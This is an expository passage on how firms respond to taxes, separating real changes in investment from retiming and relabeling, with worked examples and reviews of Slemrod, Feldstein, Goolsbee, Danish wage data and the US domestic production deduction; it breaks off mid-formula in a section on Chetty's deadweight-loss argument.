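# Real responses and relabeling: how firms react to taxes and regulation, and what their reactions show about their objectives

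## What separates a real response from a change in timing or a relabeling?

When a government changes a tax or a regulation, firms and households may change what they make, buy or build, or they may change only the date of a transaction or the name under which it appears on a tax return. Economists who study taxes and government spending call a change in production, investment, hiring or consumption a real response. They have tried for about four decades to measure real responses separately, because reported profit can fall when a firm closes a workshop or when it merely records the same income under a different heading. The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to infer a firm's objective from how it reacts to an obstacle, as people now try to do with AI systems.

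Suppose a furniture maker pays 20 percent of its profit in tax. In October the government announces that the rate will rise to 30 percent on January 1.

The firm drops its plan to buy a new saw. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published the standard model of investment in 1967, and Lester and Olbert (2025) start from it in *Firms’ real and reporting responses to taxation*. In this model, a machine is worth buying only if each dollar spent on it earns at least r(1 − τz)/(1 − τ) a year before tax, where r is the yearly cost of tying up a dollar in the machine when there is no tax, τ is the tax rate, and z is the share of the price that the firm can deduct from its profit. With r at 10 percent and z at 80 percent, the required return is 10.5 percent under the old tax and about 10.9 percent under the new one. A saw that would earn 10.7 percent is therefore worth buying under the old tax but not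 under the new one.

The firm also bills a customer in December for an order it would normally bill in January, though the customer gets the same tables. If the tax rules date a sale by its invoice, the $100,000 of profit on that order is taxed at the old rate, and the firm saves $10,000.

Then the bookkeeper moves an engineer's $50,000 salary from "maintenance" to "research", though the engineer still does the same job, oiling the saws. Suppose the country lets firms deduct 150% of their research costs. The relabeling adds $25,000 to the firm's deductions, which saves it $5,000 in tax at the old rate and $7,500 at the new one.

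Lastly, the firm sells a table for $2,000 in cash and leaves the sale out of its books. That saves $600 in tax, where it would have saved $400 before.

Giving up the saw is a real response. The early invoice is a timing response, because the tax changes only the date of the transaction. The engineer's new heading is relabeling, a change in how the firm classifies, reports or legally structures an activity that stays much the same. The hidden sale also leaves the activity unchanged, but it is evasion because it is illegal. Avoidance lowers the tax bill by lawful means. Whether a response is legal is a separate question from what it changes. "Research" may be a defensible heading for part of the salary if the engineer spends half the week testing new joints, but the firm has filed a false return if the engineer has never done any research.

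### Bases, rates and thresholds

The tax base is the amount to which a tax rate applies, which here is the firm's profit as the tax rules define it. The marginal rate is the rate on the next dollar, and the net-of-tax rate is one minus the marginal rate, or the share of that dollar the taxpayer keeps. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2009) gives the example of an American couple with taxable income above $357,700 in 2008, who faced a federal marginal rate of 35 percent and so a net-of-tax rate of 65 percent. Economists usually work with the net-of-tax rate because it measures what the taxpayer gains from one more dollar of income. When the furniture maker's tax rate rises by half, from 20 to 30 percent, the amount it keeps from the next dollar falls by only 12.5 percent, from 80 cents to 70. The elasticity of taxable income,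 the usual summary measure of how taxpayers respond, is the percentage change in reported income when the net-of-tax rate rises by one percent.

Many taxes change at a threshold. At a kink, the marginal rate changes. For example, a firm might pay 20 percent on its first $100,000 of profit and 30 percent only on profit beyond that. At a notch, the total tax jumps, as it would if a firm reporting more than $100,000 owed 30 percent on all of its profit. One extra dollar of profit would then raise the firm's tax from $20,000 to just over $30,000, and it would have to earn about $114,300 to keep as much after tax as it did at $100,000.

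Bunching occurs when more taxpayers are on the favorable side of such a threshold than a smooth spread of incomes would put there. It is good evidence that taxpayers noticed the threshold, but a cluster of firms at $99,000 does not by itself show whether they turned down orders, delayed invoices or understated their figures.

### Where avoidance ends and evasion begins

Many later writers follow the definitions in Slemrod and Yitzhaki's *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (1999). They define a real response as one in which the tax changes the relative prices of different activities, so the taxpayer chooses a different basket of goods and leisure. Avoidance is a legal effort to pay less tax without changing the basket. Their examples of avoidance include reorganizing a business under another legal form, renaming a consumer loan as a home equity loan, and paying an adviser to point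 out that something the taxpayer already does is deductible. They also count retiming as avoidance, but it is more useful to treat it separately, because income that a firm pulls forward into December is missing in January, whereas a new label can lower the tax bill every year.

Slemrod and Yitzhaki cite Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916) to distinguish avoidance from evasion. Holmes wrote that any legal line puts each case either on the safe side or on the wrong one, and that a party on the safe side is "none the worse legally" for having used everything the law permits. In his view, an act that people condemn as evasion is on the wrong side. Slemrod and Yitzhaki conclude that illegality distinguishes evasion from avoidance, though they add that there are many gray areas in practice.

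Their quotation leaves out the end of Holmes's sentence, where he locates the line by "the policy if not by the mere letter of the law." On that wording the line is much less clear, because a firm could comply with every word of a statute and still be on the wrong side if its arrangement defeats the statute's purpose.

The facts of the case show why Holmes might have wanted the extra clause. George Bullen, a resident of Wisconsin, had conveyed nearly a million dollars in stocks, bonds and notes to a trust company in Chicago. He kept the right to revoke the trust, revoked it once before setting it up again on the same terms, and drew all of its income until he died. His heirs argued that Wisconsin could not levy its inheritance tax on the fund. Holmes accepted that the deeds were not a sham. They transferred title and had a purpose apart from tax, since Bullen and his wife were both in poor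 health and either might have become unable to manage the money. But Bullen had never given up control, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the tax stand, though Holmes expressly declined to call the arrangement an evasion.

The economist John Kay proposed a different test in 1980, which Slemrod and Yitzhaki mention in a footnote. He defined evasion as concealing or misrepresenting a transaction, and avoidance as admitting the facts but arranging them so that the tax treatment differs from what the legislature intended. Bullen's trust is clearly avoidance by this test, because everyone could read the deeds. The furniture maker's unrecorded sale is evasion under either test.

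### Slemrod's hierarchy

Joel Slemrod, an economist at the University of Michigan, ranked responses to taxes by strength. The timing of transactions responds most, financial and accounting choices come in the middle, and real activity responds least. He states this most plainly in a footnote to *How costly is a large, redistributive public sector?* (1998). He developed the ranking in work from 1990 and 1992, and Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, credits the three-tier version to Slemrod (1995), in *Income Creation or Income Shifting?*. Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, calls the middle tier "renaming" responses.

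The ranking was an interpretation of what had just happened in the United States. Congress cut the top rate of personal income tax from 70 to 50 percent in 1981, and then to 28 percent in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which also removed many deductions and exemptions. Enthusiasts for the cuts had expected much more work, saving and investment, but the economy responded far less than they had hoped, according to *Do Taxes Matter?* (Slemrod 1992). Robert Moffitt and Mark Wilhelm later found that high-income men of prime working age worked slightly fewer hours in 1989 than in 1983, and detected no effect of the 1986 cut on their hours. Nada Eissa found a large response among married women at the very top of the income distribution, whose labor supply rose 18 percent relative to a comparison group, but these women earn only a small part of the income at the top.

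The 1986 tax act greatly changed when people sold assets. It raised the top effective tax rate on capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, from 20 to 28 percent, starting in 1987. Owners could choose to sell before the increase, and Americans realized 96.3 percent more capital gains in 1986 than in 1985, according to Slemrod (1996) in *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s*.

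Firms also relabeled income after the act, which pushed the top personal rate below the corporate rate for the first time since the federal income tax began. The owners of a small company could now save tax by electing what American tax law calls S status, which made the company's profit count as their personal income. Companies filed 375,000 such elections in the first half of 1987, compared with roughly 150,000 per half-year between 1983 and 1986. The personal income that rich households reported rose sharply after the reform, and Slemrod concluded that much of the rise was "income shifting" between tax bases or years, rather than "income creation" through additional work.

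The ranking may not generalize far, because the evidence for it comes largely from two reforms in one country, and more from wealthy households and the small businesses they own than from large companies. The 1986 act also changed the structure of the tax system along with the rates. In a comment printed with Slemrod's chapter, Don Fullerton argued that most of the relabeling was a response to the new structure, above all to the personal rate falling below the corporate rate, and that economists should not attribute it to the rate cut itself. His argument is persuasive, and if he is right, the amount of relabeling, the middle tier of the ranking, depends on which labels are available in the tax code at the time. A cut of the same size that left the personal rate above the corporate rate would have given owners much less reason to relabel their income.

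The bottom tier is open to a similar doubt, which Slemrod himself raised in 1992. Real activity may have changed little because people are unwilling to trade work against leisure, or saving against spending. Another possible reason is that a reform changes people's opportunities in complicated ways, so that a large cut in the headline rate produces only a small change in the reward for working or investing.

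Lester and Olbert, who apply the hierarchy to firms, describe it as a sequence in which firms first alter the timing of transactions, then recharacterize them through accounting choices, and only then make the real change. The hierarchy in the 1998 footnote ranks responses by their size, not by the order in which firms make them. Both claims could be true, but they need different evidence, and testing the sequence requires following the same firms over several years.

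### Why the boundary is hard to draw

In their review of research on firms, Lester and Olbert follow Christian Leuz and Peter Wysocki in defining a real effect as a change in what a firm does that alters its "tangible transactions" with stakeholders such as workers, suppliers and customers. Investment is the leading example, along with other decisions about where resources go. In practice, they look mostly at investment and employment. Their standard example of a reporting response is a firm that reclassifies an expense as research and development to claim a larger tax credit, though the expense had nothing to do with research.

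They concede that the two are hard to separate, partly because reporting changes can have real consequences later, through channels such as feedback from capital markets and learning by managers. If the furniture workshop reports a lower profit to save tax and shows its bank the same accounts, the bank may lend it less, and the workshop may then hire fewer carpenters. Or the directors may read in the accounts that the workshop spends $50,000 a year on research, see no new products, and cut the research budget, which means dismissing the engineer who keeps the saws running.

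Research on American state taxes has found such a link between relabeling and real activity. Some states introduced "add-back" rules, which targeted reporting by disallowing certain deductions that companies had used to move income from patents and other intangible property across state borders. A 2021 study by Li and colleagues, which Lester and Olbert discuss, found that firms shifted less income afterwards and also obtained fewer patents. By closing off a way to relabel income, the rules had made the underlying activity less attractive.

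The chance to relabel income can also lead firms to make real investments. For many years, American companies' affiliates in Puerto Rico paid essentially no tax on their profits to either government. A company could therefore gain by reporting mainland profits there, but only if it had an affiliate on the island. Harry Grubert and Slemrod used data on individual firms to model the decisions to invest and to shift income together. Slemrod reports that, according to their model, the chance to shift income was the predominant reason for American investment in Puerto Rico.

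The line between a change in timing and a real response can also be unclear. Nothing in the workshop changes if the furniture maker only sends its invoice early, but if the tax rules date a sale by delivery, the firm has to finish the tables in December, perhaps with paid overtime, and the timing response includes some extra labor. Another example is the American estate tax, which applies to what people leave when they die. Researchers studied periods when the tax was about to change and found a small effect on the date of death. People may have held on a little longer, but Slemrod cautions that some of the effect may be on the reported date, since relatives may have adjusted the paperwork.

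A change of legal form can fall into two of these categories. An ordinary American corporation pays tax on its own profit. If it elects S status, its owners generally report the profit on their personal returns instead, but Slemrod and Yitzhaki point out that the company remains a corporation in law. Its creditors still have a claim only on the company's assets. Apart from some restrictions, chiefly on the number of shareholders, little changes beyond the tax treatment, so the election is about as close to pure relabeling as actual cases get.

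Now suppose the furniture maker's owners turn the corporation into a general partnership. The profit again goes onto their personal returns, and the workshop makes the same tables. But general partners are personally liable for the firm's debts, so if a large customer fails to pay, the bank can pursue the owners' houses. The bank may therefore offer a cheaper loan, and the owners may turn down a risky order they would once have accepted. Slemrod and Yitzhaki list a change of legal form among their examples of avoidance. The new loan and the refused order are real effects under the definition Lester and Olbert use. An economist can classify the switch itself as relabeling and the effects of the new liability as a real response, but that requires data on the firm's loans and orders, which a tax return does not contain.

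## Why do firms often change the date or the label before they change what they do?

A firm can redate an invoice or move a salary to another heading with a few hours of a bookkeeper's time. If it decides not to buy a new saw, it loses whatever the saw would have earned. A tax increase can give a firm reason to do both, and a small model shows how far it will go with each.

### A model with two choices

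The model comes from Coles, Patel and colleagues, in *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?*, who use it to interpret American corporate tax returns. The firm chooses its capital K, which stands for everything it uses in production, including workers. It also chooses a paper adjustment p, the amount of profit it keeps off this year's tax return by changing dates or labels. It picks K and p to make this sum as large as possible:

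−rK + (1 − τ)(π(K) − p) + p − c(p)

As before, r is the cost of capital, τ is the tax rate and π(K) is the profit the capital produces. The firm reports a profit of π(K) − p and pays tax on that amount. Keeping p out of reported profit costs the firm c(p), which covers the accountant's overtime, any penalties and, if the firm has only postponed the income, the tax it will owe next year. Each dollar is harder to move than the one before, so c(p) rises more and more steeply.

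One more dollar of paper adjustment saves τ in tax and costs c′(p), the marginal cost. The firm goes on adjusting until the two are equal:

c′(p) = τ

One more dollar of capital adds π′(K) to profit, and the firm keeps 1 − τ of that. It invests until what it keeps just covers the cost of the capital:

(1 − τ)π′(K) = r

This is Hall and Jorgenson's investment rule again, with the deductible share of a machine's price set to zero. The paper adjustment p does not appear in it because the firm pays the full tax rate on the next dollar it earns, however much profit it has already moved off its tax return. In this model, therefore, paper adjustments do not reduce the tax's effect on investment.

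The furniture maker from the earlier example earns a profit of $200,000 when the tax rate is 20 percent. Moving p thousand dollars of profit on paper costs it p²/200 thousand dollars. The marginal cost is p/100, which equals the tax rate when p is 20. Moving the twentieth thousand costs $195 and saves $200 in tax, while moving the twenty-first would cost $205 and save the same $200. The bookkeeper therefore moves $20,000, and the firm reports a profit of $180,000.

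Coles and colleagues choose a form for π(K) that makes profit proportional to (1 − τ)^e and capital proportional to (1 − τ)^(1+e). The exponent e is the real elasticity, the percentage by which profit rises when the net-of-tax rate rises by one percent. The example sets e at 0.3, close to their estimate for private American corporations.

Now the tax rate rises to 30 percent. Profit falls to 200 × (0.7/0.8)^0.3, or about 192, and p rises from 20 to 30. Taxable income falls by nearly 18, from 180 to about 162. The loss of real profit accounts for just under 8 of that, or 44 percent, and the bookkeeper's increase in p accounts for the other 10. Taxable income has fallen by 9.9 percent and the net-of-tax rate by 12.5 percent, so the elasticity of taxable income is about 0.8, although the real elasticity is only 0.3.

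The workshop's capital falls by about 16 percent and its profit falls by less, because the machines it gives up earned barely more than they cost.

The split between real and paper responses depends heavily on the cost of moving profit on paper. The table repeats the example with other costs, again in thousands of dollars.

| Cost of moving p | p at a 20% tax | p at a 30% tax | Fall in taxable income | Real share of the fall |
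|---|---|---|---|---|
| p²/400 (half as costly) | 40 | 60 | 27.9 | 28% |
| p²/200 (the example) | 20 | 30 | 17.9 | 44% |
| p²/100 (twice as costly) | 10 | 15 | 12.9 | 61% |
| p²/20 (ten times as costly) | 2 | 3 | 8.9 | 89% |

Profit falls by 8 and capital by 16 percent in every row. When paper adjustment costs little, the real response is a smaller share of the total but not a smaller dollar amount. A low real share therefore does not show that a firm left its operations unchanged.

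### Why the paper comes first

So far the model has left out the time the firm takes to adjust to the tax increase. The firm decides on its paper and real responses on the same day, but the paper one shows up first. The bookkeeper can finish in time for the first tax return, while the workshop already owns its saws, and a used saw may sell for much less than it is worth to the firm. Suppose the firm stops replacing machines and loses 10 percent of them a year to wear, so that it takes about 20 months to shed 16 percent of its capital. After one year its profit is about 195 and its taxable income about 165. The real response then makes up only a third of the fall in taxable income, compared with 44 percent once the firm has finished adjusting.

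Lester and Olbert argue that if buying or selling real assets involves large costs, a firm may change dates and accounting labels instead of making the investment that a tax incentive was meant to produce, and that investment may never happen.

An announced change in the tax rate also makes it unusually profitable to shift income from one date to another. If the rate stays at 20 percent, a firm that moves $1,000 of income from December to January saves $200 now and owes $200 a year later. At 6 percent interest, the later payment is worth $189 today, so the firm gains $11. If the rate is about to drop from 30 to 20 percent, the firm saves $300 now and owes the same $200 later, so it gains $111 by holding back an invoice for a few days. After the rate has dropped, the same delay at the end of a later year gains the firm only $11 again.

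### When easy avoidance protects real activity

In the example, the cost of moving a dollar depends only on how many dollars the firm moves. *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation* (Slemrod 1998) lets this cost depend on true income as well. The model describes a person deciding how much to work, but the same reasoning applies to a firm deciding how much to invest.

A larger workshop has more invoices to redate, and a missing $20,000 is less conspicuous in a profit of $400,000 than in one of $200,000. Extra profit therefore makes avoidance easier, which Slemrod calls the avoidance-facilitating effect. This lowers the effective tax rate on earning more.

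Suppose the furniture maker's cost of paper adjustment is p²/π(K), which equals the old cost when profit is 200 but falls as profit grows. The effective marginal rate is then 19 percent when the official rate is 20 percent, and 27.75 percent when the official rate is 30 percent. The tax increase reduces profit by 6.7 instead of 7.9. If paper adjustment costs half as much, profit falls by only 5.7. With this cost, easier avoidance reduces the real response as well as its share of the total.

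Slemrod also considers an extreme case in which the cost of avoidance depends only on the income a person reports. The tax then affects how much people work only by making them poorer. A firm in that position would choose an income to report, and that figure would determine both its tax and its avoidance costs. Buying another saw would raise its profit without changing the income it reports, so the firm would invest as if there were no tax. Few firms can be in quite this position, because a workshop that reports $50,000 can more easily defend that figure if it earned $60,000 than if it earned $600,000.

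The American add-back rules described in the previous section fit Slemrod's version better than the simple model. When states closed a way to shift patent income, firms obtained fewer patents. Under the simple model, the number of patents would not have changed.

Slemrod concludes that a weak real response to a tax is ambiguous evidence about preferences. It may mean that people have little wish to change what they do, or that they can easily avoid the tax. Statistical analysis generally cannot separate the two explanations unless the researcher can observe something that makes avoidance easier or harder. For example, using American estate tax returns from 1916 to 1996, Slemrod reports that the tax reduces the reported estates of the richest half percent of the population by 10.5 percent. That figure combines lower saving with more avoidance, and he points out that people who can easily avoid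 the tax also have little reason to save less.

### All parties, all taxes, all costs

The two-choice model puts every obstacle to paper adjustment into one cost, c(p). The framework that Myron Scholes and Mark Wolfson developed in the 1980s and early 1990s describes what that cost includes. They held that good tax planning has to consider all the parties to a transaction, all taxes and all costs. Stanford Graduate School of Business's page for *Taxes and Business Strategy* quotes the book's warning that taxes are "only one among many business costs."

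Whether the furniture maker gains by billing early also depends on how its customer is taxed. Suppose the customer is a hotel that pays $250,000 for the tables, can deduct the whole price when the bill arrives, and faces the same rise in its tax rate from 20 to 30 percent. By billing in December, the furniture maker saves $10,000 on its profit of $100,000, but the hotel loses $25,000 because it deducts the price at 20 percent instead of 30. The hotel will refuse the early bill or ask for a discount larger than the furniture maker's saving. A school that pays no tax would not care about the date, so the furniture maker could bill it early at almost no cost.

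"All taxes" includes what Scholes and Wolfson call implicit taxes, which investors pay by accepting a lower return on an asset that the tax law favors. If a taxable bond pays 5 percent and a tax-free bond pays 4 percent, a firm with a 20 percent tax rate earns 4 percent after tax on either, so it has no reason to switch to the tax-free bond unless its tax rate rises.

Concerns other than tax can even lead a firm to pay more tax than it owes. Reporting lower profits reduces the tax bill, but managers who want to impress shareholders have a reason to report higher ones. Coles and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Erickson and others, which found that some firms had paid millions of dollars in tax on earnings they had allegedly invented.

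Shevlin (2020), in *An Overview of Academic Tax Accounting Research Drawing on U.S. Multinational Taxation*, distinguishes effective tax planning from tax minimization. The goal of effective planning is the highest after-tax return, which may mean passing up a legal tax saving. So a firm that leaves a loophole unused may still care about its tax bill, because using the loophole might have cost more than it saved.

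The first empirical studies to use the framework followed the 1986 tax act. According to Lester and Olbert, they often found that firms relied mainly on reporting responses. Edward Maydew, for example, studied companies that could carry losses back, that is, set a current loss against an earlier year's profit and collect a refund. Because the act lowered the corporate rate, a loss was worth more against a year taxed at the old rate than against a later one. Maydew found that the companies had managed their reported earnings in response.

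### What happened when people knew the date in advance

The best evidence on timing comes from tax changes people could anticipate. The classic case is 1986, when realized capital gains in the United States nearly doubled just before the tax rate on them rose from 20 to 28 percent. An owner with a $100,000 gain could pay $20,000 now or $28,000 later. If money earns 6 percent a year after tax, $20,000 grows to $28,000 in a little under six years. Owners who planned to sell within that time therefore gained by selling in 1986, while those who planned to hold their shares for decades did better by waiting.

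This arithmetic implies that taxpayers made sales during the surge that they would otherwise have made in the years just after it. Early studies compared taxpayers with different rates at one point in time and found that sales of shares were very sensitive to tax, but this method could not separate temporary responses from permanent ones. Slemrod reports that later studies, which followed the same taxpayers over several years, found that the temporary response was much larger than the permanent one.

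The result was similar for executive pay when the top federal income tax rate rose from 31 to 39.6 percent in 1993. Austan Goolsbee (2000), in *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, followed several thousand corporate executives from 1991 to 1995. He compared executives who were affected to different degrees and allowed for responses in the year before the increase took effect. Their taxable income fell sharply after the increase, with a short-run elasticity above one, but almost all of the decline came from a change in the timing of their pay.

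Most of that change came from stock options, which give an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Executives largely decide when to exercise that right, and so when they receive the income. Someone with options worth $1 million could save $86,000 by exercising them at the end of 1992 instead of in 1993. Salaries and bonuses hardly responded in Goolsbee's data. These few executives accounted for as much as 20 percent of the change in wage and salary income among the million richest taxpayers, and one person alone accounted for more than 2 percent.

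Comparing the years just before and after such a date gives a misleading elasticity. Suppose an executive does the same work each year for $1 million, but moves $100,000 of pay from 1993 into 1992. The executive's tax returns show $1.1 million in 1992 and $900,000 in 1993, a fall of 18 percent. The net-of-tax rate fell by 12.5 percent, so the estimated elasticity is about 1.5. The $100,000 counts twice because it raises pay in the first year and lowers it in the second. Comparing 1991 with 1994 gives an elasticity of zero, because the move didn't change pay in either year.

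According to Chicago Booth, Goolsbee concludes that over the long term a tax on the rich creates about as much inefficiency as a tax on the middle class. Because his data cover only top executives, they are weaker evidence for this comparison than for his claim that the large early responses did not last.

Other studies have had mixed results. Sammartino and Weiner found that bonuses moved in national figures around the 1993 tax increase. Bradley Heim studied the American tax reforms of 2001 and 2003 with a method like Goolsbee's and found no significant retiming. All these studies used yearly or national figures, which make it hard to see a payment that moves by a few weeks.

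### Danish wages, month by month

In *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income*, Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov studied a Danish tax reform that parliament passed in May 2009 and that took effect on January 1, 2010. They used the wage records that employers have sent to the tax agency every month since January 2008, which cover every employee. The reform lowered the top marginal rate on earnings from about 63 to 56 percent, which raised the net-of-tax rate of high earners by 18 percent. For employees just below the top bracket, the net-of-tax rate rose by only 2 percent.

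Danish law taxes wages when the employer pays them, and it lets an employer pay up to six months after the work is done. An employee could therefore ask for December's pay in January and save about 7 percent of it in tax. In October 2009 a tax agency official said publicly that this was legal.

The researchers compared 219,179 private-sector employees who earned more than 35,000 kroner a month in 2008 with about 109,500 who earned between 30,000 and 35,000. Relative to the lower-paid group, the high earners' wages were 3 percent below their expected level in November 2009 and 5 percent below it in December. In January 2010 they were 9 percent above it, which almost exactly made up for the shortfall of the previous two months.

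The shift in pay is unlikely to reflect a change in when people worked. Only about 3 percent of the high earners moved any substantial pay, and those who did moved large amounts. If people had worked less in December and more in January, the shift would probably have been smaller and more widespread.

The monthly data also show how much the moved pay affects the usual elasticity estimate. Comparing all of 2009 with all of 2010 gives 0.10. When Kreiner and colleagues left out December and January, the estimate fell to 0.03. Also leaving out November reduced it to 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using only December and January, they got about 0.9.

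Three unusual months are enough to produce almost the whole yearly estimate of 0.10. The 8 percent of a month's pay missing at the end of 2009 lowered that year's income by about 0.7 percent, and the extra 9 percent in January raised 2010's by about the same amount, which makes a gap of about 1.4 percent between the two years. The high earners' net-of-tax rate had risen by 16 percentage points more than the comparison group's, and 1.4 divided by 16 is about 0.09.

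Most people did not take the opportunity, which the simple model does not predict. In a telephone survey, only 17 percent of the high earners knew that waiting until January was both profitable and legal. Fewer than one in ten of those who knew moved any pay. Some may have needed the money in December, since moving pay was less common among people with little in the bank.

Employers also had to agree, as Scholes and Wolfson would have pointed out. Between 5 and 6 percent of high earners in firms with fewer than 25 employees moved pay, compared with about 1 percent in firms with 500 or more. Among the five best-paid people in each firm, however, the share was about 6 percent in both large and small firms. Kreiner and colleagues found no sign that high earners in the public sector moved pay. Large firms and public bodies may have worried about bad publicity, which tax returns don't record.

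Lower taxes may still lead people to work more even if the elasticity is near zero in the first year. An employee on a fixed contract may have to change jobs before working longer hours, which can take more than a year. Kreiner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that studies over longer periods tend to find larger elasticities. Coles and colleagues warn that their estimate of firms' real response may be a lower bound for the long run. Estimates from a short period can therefore be too high or too low, because they include the burst of retiming but miss much of the slow real adjustment.

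A longer window also has problems. When Kreiner and colleagues compared 2009 with 2011, the estimate was 0.08, and retiming could still account for more than half of it, because the 2009 figures were missing the postponed pay. Over several years, other influences also have more time to make the two groups' pay diverge, and a new reform may take effect before the old one has had its full effect. The 2010 reform was Denmark's sixth in 25 years. Reforms this frequent make retiming a regular feature of the tax system, even though the retiming around each reform is temporary.

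### A deduction for domestic production

Lester (2019), in *Made in the U.S.A.?*, comes closest to testing whether firms change dates and labels before they change real activity. She studied the Domestic Production Activities Deduction, which Congress created in 2004 to encourage manufacturing in the United States. A company could deduct 3 percent of its income from domestic production in 2005, rising to 9 percent in 2010. At the 35 percent corporate tax rate, this lowered the tax rate on that income by about one percentage point at first and about three by 2010.

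A company could benefit from the deduction without building anything, either by reporting income in a later year, when the percentage was higher, or by attributing more of its worldwide income to production at home. Using confidential data from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, Lester found that firms shifted income across time and across borders before they invested more. Domestic investment was higher only from 2010, by an average of $95.5 million to $143.6 million, and only among firms that operated solely in the United States. Multinational companies that claimed the deduction invested abroad instead.

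The firms that invested more also reduced their American workforce, which suggests that they were replacing workers with machines. The deduction was a late success if judged only by capital spending, but a policymaker who cared about manufacturing jobs would have had reason to object to it.

Lester attributes the delay in investment to firms making the other responses first. But the deduction also reached its highest value in 2010, so firms may have invested then because the incentive was larger, and not simply because they had run out of easier options. A saving of one percentage point may have been enough to justify new paperwork but not a new factory. Both explanations assume that paper adjustments cost less than investment. Under the second, however, firms might never have invested if the deduction had stayed at 3 percent.

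The contrast between domestic firms and multinationals is consistent with Slemrod's model, in which firms with more ways to adjust on paper have less need to change their real activity. But multinationals also have more places to build a factory, which could produce the same contrast without any avoidance.

For multinationals, it is uncertain even whether the real change or the reporting change comes first, which Lester and Olbert call a "chicken–egg" problem. A company may open a plant in a low-tax country for ordinary business reasons and later start reporting more of its profit there. Or it may shift the profit first, then add staff and buildings to make the arrangement look credible to tax authorities. It may also plan both together from the start, in which case neither came first, even if the accounts record one before the other.

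## What does the elasticity of taxable income measure, and what does it miss?

The elasticity of taxable income, written here as ε, is the percentage change in taxable income divided by the percentage change in the net-of-tax rate. For the furniture maker it is about 0.79. An economist can calculate it from tax returns without knowing that the firm gave up a saw, redated its invoices and moved the engineer's salary to another heading. This is convenient because tax agencies hold millions of returns but few records of firms' equipment. In the 1990s the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein argued that economists don't need these details to measure how much a tax costs society, because the total response is enough.

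### A large number from the 1986 reform

Feldstein (1995), in *The Effect of Marginal Tax Rates on Taxable Income*, followed more than 4,000 American taxpayers through the 1986 tax act, which cut some people's rates much more than others'. He used these differences to estimate the elasticity of taxable income and found that it was at least one.

*Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax* (Feldstein 1999) calculates the elasticity by comparing taxpayers whose marginal rates fell by different amounts between 1985 and 1988. Those with the highest rates in 1985, 49 or 50 percent, faced about 28 percent in 1988, so their net-of-tax rate rose by 42.2 percent. For those who started with rates of 42 to 45 percent, it rose by 25.6 percent. Taxable income grew by 44.8 percent in the top group and by 20.3 percent in the group below. The top group's income therefore grew by 24.5 percentage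 points more, while its net-of-tax rate rose by 16.6 points more, which gives an elasticity of 1.48. Comparing the top group with people who had paid lower rates than either group gave 1.25, and comparing the second group with them gave 1.04.

Feldstein left out capital gains and anyone who had set up an S corporation, so the estimates exclude some of the most obvious relabeling of those years. But they assume that, without the reform, the incomes of the best paid would have grown as fast as other people's. If high incomes were growing faster for other reasons, the estimates are too high.

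These estimates are far above what researchers had found for hours of work. Feldstein attributed the difference to the other things people can change besides their hours. They can put in less effort per hour, take part of their pay in untaxed forms such as health insurance or a nicer office, or spend more on deductible expenses such as mortgage interest.

### Why the kind of response might not matter

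When a firm pays $100 in tax, the government receives the $100, so society as a whole has not lost it. The loss to society, which economists call deadweight loss or excess burden, is what taxpayers give up beyond the amount the government receives.

At a 20 percent tax rate, the furniture maker spends 80 cents on capital to earn its last dollar of profit, and 20 cents on an accountant's time to move its last dollar on paper. If it earns one dollar less, it saves the 80 cents, so society is 20 cents worse off. Moving one more dollar on paper reduces taxable income by the same dollar and also costs society 20 cents.

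The same reasoning applies in general. Let B be the firm's taxable income, and suppose the government raises the tax rate by a tiny amount, dτ.

The firm pays dτ × B more on the income it reports. It also adjusts its capital and its paperwork, but these adjustments make almost no difference to how well off it is, because it had already chosen both as well as it could. (Economists call this the envelope theorem.) The government receives the same dτ × B, so the firm's loss and the government's gain cancel out. What remains is the tax the government no longer collects because taxable income has shrunk:

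lost welfare = τ × (fall in taxable income)

This formula does not depend on why taxable income fell. As Kopczuk puts it, the taxpayer may be working less, hiring accountants or "donating to kittens", and each costs the same at the margin.

Feldstein's own proof instead used relative prices. At a 30 percent tax rate, someone who gives up a dollar of taxable pay gives up 70 cents of ordinary spending, whether in exchange for leisure, a better office or a deductible expense. The tax makes ordinary spending more expensive relative to all of these but doesn't change their prices relative to one another. Economists can therefore treat them as a single good, and the income tax as equivalent to a 43 percent sales tax (0.3 ÷ 0.7) on ordinary spending.

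This proof covers less than people often think. Feldstein notes that it does not fit illegal evasion, because evasion reduces a person's spendable income in a less regular way, and he leaves aside changes in timing. Later writers, including Slemrod and Yitzhaki, extended the claim to evasion.

For the whole of a tax, and not just a small increase, Feldstein's formula is

lost welfare = ½ × ε × τ² ÷ (1 − τ) × B

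If the government abolished the tax, the net-of-tax rate would rise by the fraction τ/(1 − τ), and taxable income would rise by ε times that fraction. Society now loses between zero and τ on each dollar of that missing income, or τ/2 on average. A person with $100,000 of taxable income, a 40 percent tax rate and an elasticity of one therefore loses about $13,300 on top of the $40,000 in tax. With an elasticity of 0.125, which Arnold Harberger used for labor supply in a classic 1964 study, the loss would be under $1,700.

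Applying the formula to American tax returns with an elasticity of 1.04 gave a welfare loss of $181 billion in 1994, about a third of personal income tax revenue. Harberger had put the loss at about 2.5 percent of revenue. Feldstein also estimated that raising every income tax rate by a tenth would bring in $56 billion if nobody reacted, but only $21.4 billion once people did. The increase would also cause another $44 billion of lost welfare, or about $2 for each dollar raised.

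### When the cost of avoidance is someone else's gain

The argument assumes that when a firm spends 20 cents to move a dollar on paper, society loses the 20 cents. This is true if the money pays for an accountant's time, which could have been spent on something useful. But if the firm pays the 20 cents as a fine, the government receives it, so society doesn't lose it.

Chetty (2008), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, separates the two. A resource cost uses up output, while a transfer cost passes money to someone else. Suppose that moving one more dollar of profit costs the furniture maker c′(p) in accountants' time and f′(p) in expected fines. The firm stops where the two together equal the tax it saves:

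c′(p) + f′(p) = τ

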